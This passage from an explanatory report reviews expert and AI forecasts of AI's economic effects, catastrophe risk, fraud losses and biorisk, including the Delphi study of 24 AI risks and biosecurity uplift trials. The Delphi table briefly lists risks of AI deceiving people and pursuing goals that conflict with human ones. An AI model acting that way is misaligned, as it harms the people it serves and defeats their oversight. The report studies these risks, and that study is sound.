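The total is 6.05. Disagreement about pace (0.65) is more than three times as large as disagreement about effects (0.19), so these two forecasters fit Cunningham's description. The real economists do not:

| Share of the variance | A and B | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
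|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about pace | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about pace | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of growth in 2030, economists' disagreement about AI's effects is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Most of the variance, however, comes from each economist's own uncertainty. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement made up about half of the variance. The economists were probably closer together because they started from the same long record of growth, and no such record exists for AI companionship or AI-discovered drugs. AI experts disagreed much more about jobs, and their disagreement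 about effects accounts for 62% of the variance in their labor force participation forecasts for 2050.

The result depends heavily on the economists expecting rapid progress to have little effect on growth. The fourth step multiplies disagreement about pace by the square of the distance between the scenarios. That distance is 5.36 points for A and B but only about one point for the economists, so the same disagreement about pace has roughly one twenty-ninth of the effect. It would matter a great deal among people who think rapid progress would bring 8% growth. Cunningham's conclusion could therefore be right about published forecasts, some of which come from people who expect enormous effects, while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme views.

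The scenarios also do not fully separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Each one combines software with robotics, and the rapid one has no upper limit. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may therefore have different capabilities in mind, and the method would count that as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because respondents' written reasons show that they mostly deviated from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

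They also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. The economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was, with a quarter giving it 17% or less and another quarter 60% or more, and merging the scenarios hides much of this disagreement. But growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation the hidden disagreement accounts for under 2% of the variance, still far below 16%.

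In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the survey. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but their median forecast for economic growth if it happened was 3.0%, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. Experts disagree about whether AI that could do AI research by itself would transform the economy, and METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute because of this disagreement.

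### A conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The panel's conditional forecasts give the risk of catastrophe in worlds where AI progress happens to be slow or rapid, and those worlds may differ in other ways. Slowing AI down therefore might not cut the risk by the four-fifths that the figures suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the problem with an election. If a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, a bad economy will often follow its victories even if its policies do no harm.

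A race between countries could similarly make both rapid AI progress and catastrophe more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race, and that rapid progress has a 60% chance with a race and 20% without one. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 8% with a race and 2% without, however fast AI improves. There would then be a race in three-quarters of the cases with rapid progress and a third of the cases without it. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly give a 6.5% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 4% if it isn't, even though the pace of progress has no effect on the risk in this example.

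The median expert expected cybercrime losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, so part of the gap must reflect what rapid progress by 2030 would imply about AI, and perhaps about the world, in 2026. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about their estimate of 10 million jobs.

Organisers can reduce the problem by adding more conditions. In the race example, asking about each pace of progress with and without a race would give 8% with a race and 2% without one, whether progress was rapid or slow, which would show that pace made no difference. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but not for AI forecasters. Adding conditions works only if someone thinks of the ones that matter. AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary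 ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025.

The institute plans to use Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to measure how well AI systems distinguish the two kinds of forecast. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can observe both what usually accompanies an event and what the event causes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and the real world. This is a reasonable hope, but it is untested.

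### Very small probabilities

The ratio of 12.5 for 2030 depends on a forecast of 0.08%, or one in 1,250. If the median expert had said 0.2%, the ratio would have been 5, and at 0.05% it would have been 20. Few people can tell these probabilities apart by intuition, and they have no record of past cases to help them.

People who have studied the subject can also differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports on a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The median of such forecasts depends mostly on how many people from each group are on the panel.

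AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities are guesses that look like measurements. Most probabilities that policymakers see come from a validated model or method, so people tend to trust a figure more than a vague worry. A government that limits people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, which it cannot properly do if the forecast is a guess. The objection is specific to existential risk, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable.

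The ratios may be more reliable than the probabilities. Someone who overstates every risk threefold will still give the right ratio between two scenarios, because the error cancels. This helps with 2050 and 2100, where the forecasts are large enough for people to think about. But seeing the scenarios side by side may encourage respondents to give different answers because they think they are expected to. Organisers could test this by showing each respondent only one scenario.

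Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. Smaller disasters will happen often enough to score the forecasts, and those scores may help assess the forecasts of larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. These estimates roughly agree with the human panel's, but the AI systems have probably read many human forecasts, so the agreement isn't independent support.

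Estimating the chance of large disasters from the frequency of small ones also requires extrapolating across a very wide range of sizes. A disaster that kills 800 million people is nearly six orders of magnitude larger than one that kills a thousand. If each tenfold increase in size makes disasters three times rarer, the largest are about 650 times rarer than the smallest, but if it makes them ten times rarer, the largest are about 800,000 times rarer. Even a perfect count of small disasters would therefore leave the chance of the largest uncertain by a factor of more than a thousand.

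### Forecasts that nobody may score

Forecasters usually learn from results, but Harford points out that waiting for a deadline is little help when the forecast is that everyone will die. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because at most one scenario will come true. In December 2030 the panel will vote on which scenario best fits the state of AI, and the organisers will never be able to score the forecasts made for the others. If the economists' 14% for rapid progress is right, there is an 86% chance that their forecasts for that scenario will never be scored. The organisers also cannot use short-run accuracy to judge the long-run forecasts, because short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

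Readers can check one small part of these forecasts earlier, using the FBI's annual loss figures. The bureau published its 2025 total in April 2026, so the 2026 total should appear in spring 2027. Readers can then compare it with the experts' forecasts of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. A total well outside that range would count against the forecasts whichever scenario comes true.

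A total inside the range would be weak evidence about AI. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, reported losses rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while the number of complaints rose from about 860,000 to just over a million. The average loss per complaint grew by only about 7%, so most of the increase came from the larger number of complaints. Some of the additional complaints may have come from victims who would not have reported their losses in earlier years. Another 17% rise in complaints would add about $3.6 billion, more than half the gap between the two forecasts for 2026.

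In its 2025 report, the FBI counted losses linked to AI separately for the first time. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives a minimum of 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. Victims often can't tell whether AI produced a voice or message, so the count could rise just because people get better at recognising it.

The breakdown by type of crime may be more useful because it tests the experts' reasoning as well as their totals. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put 2025 losses at $8.6 billion for investment fraud, $3 billion for business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier, and $929 million for romance and confidence scams. All three depend on deceiving someone more than credit card and cheque fraud does, which cost $282 million. If AI-made deception is driving losses, as many of the panel's experts wrote, losses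 from the first three should grow faster than those from card and cheque fraud over the next few years.

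## Two panels that judged AI risks by type: a 24-risk Delphi study and a biosecurity study

The conditional catastrophe forecasts combined every way that AI might cause a disaster into one number, but two other studies asked about particular types of risk. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland had 272 experts compare 24 types of risk from AI in the following five years. The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked biologists and forecasters about a single risk, how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if AI reached certain test results, which they thought were still years away.

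### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited people from 37 countries who had at least two years' experience working on AI risk or at least three substantial publications on it. They emailed people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, used professional networks and posted an open volunteer form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through a colleague, 20% completed the survey. About 45% of the panel worked at universities, and only nine people worked for leading AI companies.

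The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw the spread of the group's answers, its anonymous comments and a summary of the comments. The later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may have made people less likely to change their minds.

The 24 risks come from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

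For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for each of two scenarios. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

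### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The table shows five of the risks with the highest figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
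| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigation, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The order at the top means little because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

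The panel also rated how exposed 14 sectors of the economy are. Information, finance and national security ranked at the top, and hotels, restaurants, farming and manufacturing ranked near the bottom. The information sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Finance stood out for its exposure to fraud, and health care for its exposure to loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.

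Experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, but gave them little responsibility for reducing the risks. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A few disagreed. One compared regulators to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them. Another thought that blaming developers for misuse was like blaming a knife-maker for stabbings.

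Some of this disagreement may come from the wording of the question. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm, but asked for a single rating. A regulator could score high on the first two and low on the third, so two experts could agree on all three and still give it different ratings.

### Deaths and dollars on one scale

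The scale puts a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 10,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $120 billion in damage, or $12 million per death. At that rate a million deaths would equal $12 trillion, 120 times the scale's financial threshold, so financial losses can make a risk "catastrophic" much more easily than deaths can.

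In one participant's example, a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. That loss would count as a catastrophe even if AI made almost everyone else better off.

Other participants thought AI had already passed the threshold. They read it as $20 billion a year for five years and wrote that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks already cost more than that worldwide. The FBI's minimum of $893 million for 2025 covers only one country, so it doesn't prove them wrong, but any estimate depends heavily on which losses people attribute to AI. One participant asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it, and the instructions don't seem to have settled this.

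A few such readings can raise the published figures substantially because those figures are averages. If one rater in ten gives a 90% chance of catastrophe because the losses seem to have already happened, and the other nine give 2%, the average is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, so the typical expert's figure could be well below the average. In the last AI Impacts survey, the average estimate of extinction risk was nearly twice the median.

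The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. People who divide points among a fixed set of categories tend to give some to each, and someone with no opinion who divided them equally would give catastrophe 20%. That could help explain why the panel gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, draws the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Nobody can tell how much of the 10% refers to deaths, money or damaged institutions, so the comparison is less convincing than it would be if the whole 10% referred to a million deaths. Asking about each type of harm separately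 would have resolved this, but it would have made the survey longer.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. In a pilot, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the maximum for the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls between the two levels. They also suspect that permanent authoritarian rule, which the scale puts at the same level as a million deaths, may be closer in severity to 100 million.

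### Risks that overlap

MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the 24 probabilities, since the categories overlap and the events could affect each other. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same disaster, the chance would be 10%.

The 24 risks overlap substantially. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the harm could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some of the risks also cause others. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency a low figure because any harm it caused would be counted under other risks. Both views are reasonable, but they lead experts with similar beliefs about the world to give very different numbers.

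### Who chose to answer

As in other AI surveys, worried experts may have been more willing to take part. Participants in this study also chose which risks to rate, and someone who has spent years working on a risk is likely to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues mention both problems, and also note that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America and that the participants had no particular record as forecasters.

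One question partly avoids the selection by topic, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%, and both also ranked high by severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The two questions measure slightly different things, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the middle of the ranking.

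The Delphi panel looks pessimistic beside the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI disaster of any type that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel's average for dangerous capabilities alone was higher, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Intangible harms, the use of averages and the choice of experts could all have contributed to the difference, so the two groups don't necessarily expect different futures.

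### From five years to fifteen

Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could draw on trends they could already observe. Multiplying a five-year probability by three does not give the probability by 2040, even in the simplest case, because once a catastrophe has happened, later periods don't affect whether one happens at all. If the chance is 10% in each five-year period, the chance of getting through all three without a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of at least one is about 27%, not 30%.

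Even the 27% figure assumes that the rate stays constant and the periods are independent. The table shows the results when those assumptions don't hold. Each five-year figure assumes that no catastrophe has happened before that period.

| Assumption | 2025–30 | 2030–35 | 2035–40 | All fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and independent | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Risk doubles each period | 10% | 20% | 40% | 57% |
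| Risk halves each period | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 25% chance that the true risk is 40% per period, otherwise zero | 10% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 20% |

Growing capability is the main reason to doubt a constant rate. If METR's trend continued even at its older, slower rate, the systems of 2035 to 2040 would have little in common with those the panel had in mind, and far more people and institutions would presumably depend on them. One participant expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. METR's horizon had reached 27 hours by November 2026, although only at a 50% success rate. Stronger safeguards could instead lower the risk, and we can't tell from the five-year answers which effect the experts expected to be larger.

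The last row shows why independence matters when a panel disagrees. Suppose a quarter of the experts believe the risk is 40% in each five-year period and the rest believe it is zero. Weighting them equally gives an average risk of 10% for the first five years. If those years pass safely, the pessimists are less likely to be right, so the risk for the next five years should fall. We can't tell how far below 27% the total risk would be without knowing why the experts disagree.

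Asking for several dates, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did, avoids the conversion altogether.

### A capability threshold as an early check

The biosecurity study covered a single harm and used a clearer threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh.

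The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. Respondents then considered 13 scenarios in which AI reached a given level of ability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The median estimate for that scenario was 1.5%, five times as high, and several other scenarios led to similar increases.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to compare AI with the human teams. By April 2025, about two months after the survey, they had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team.

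This matters because nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% or 1.5% a year by waiting for epidemics. A year without an epidemic is almost equally likely under both forecasts, so it would take about 57 such years to favour the lower one by even two to one. An epidemic would be evidence for the higher forecast, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

The capability threshold lets researchers check part of the forecast, when AI will reach a certain test score, without anyone being harmed. How much reaching that score raises the risk remains a judgement. It was clear in 2025 that the experts were wrong about the date by at least five years. OpenAI's risk levels for its own models, which forecasters have also tried to predict, can be used as thresholds in a similar way.

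The early result also made the 0.3% forecast out of date. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability, an overall risk of 0.3% implies at most a 20% chance that AI would have it by early 2026, because the risk without it cannot be below zero. This calculation is only approximate for medians, but once AI has the capability, someone who still trusts the conditional forecast should put the risk close to 1.5%.

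The experts also estimated how much two safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts thus expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, although nobody had tested them at that scale.

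### When a test score is not enough

Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They want researchers to link test scores to estimates of actual harm, so that they can check the link against later evidence. A 2025 trial provided some of that evidence.

Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

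| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no clear difference. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but not one large enough to produce the 20 or so successes that a 27% rate would have meant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, gives a combined estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

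Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because an AI system can give excellent written advice to someone who lacks the practical skill to use it.

Before they learned the result, respondents in this later study put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Respondents in the earlier survey had given the same answer to almost the same question. AI had passed the virology threshold months before the later study, so the earlier conditional forecast would have suggested a risk nearer 1.5%. The later respondents may not have known about the test, or they may have thought passing it meant less than the earlier panel had assumed.

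Some people revised their forecasts of harm in response to the result, although no harm had occurred. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

Their median forecast for the success rate with AI in a repeat of the trial was 7% if it was run in 2026 and 11% if it was run in 2030. If a repeat instead found 25% with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. Active Site or another group could test these forecasts by repeating the trial with newer models.
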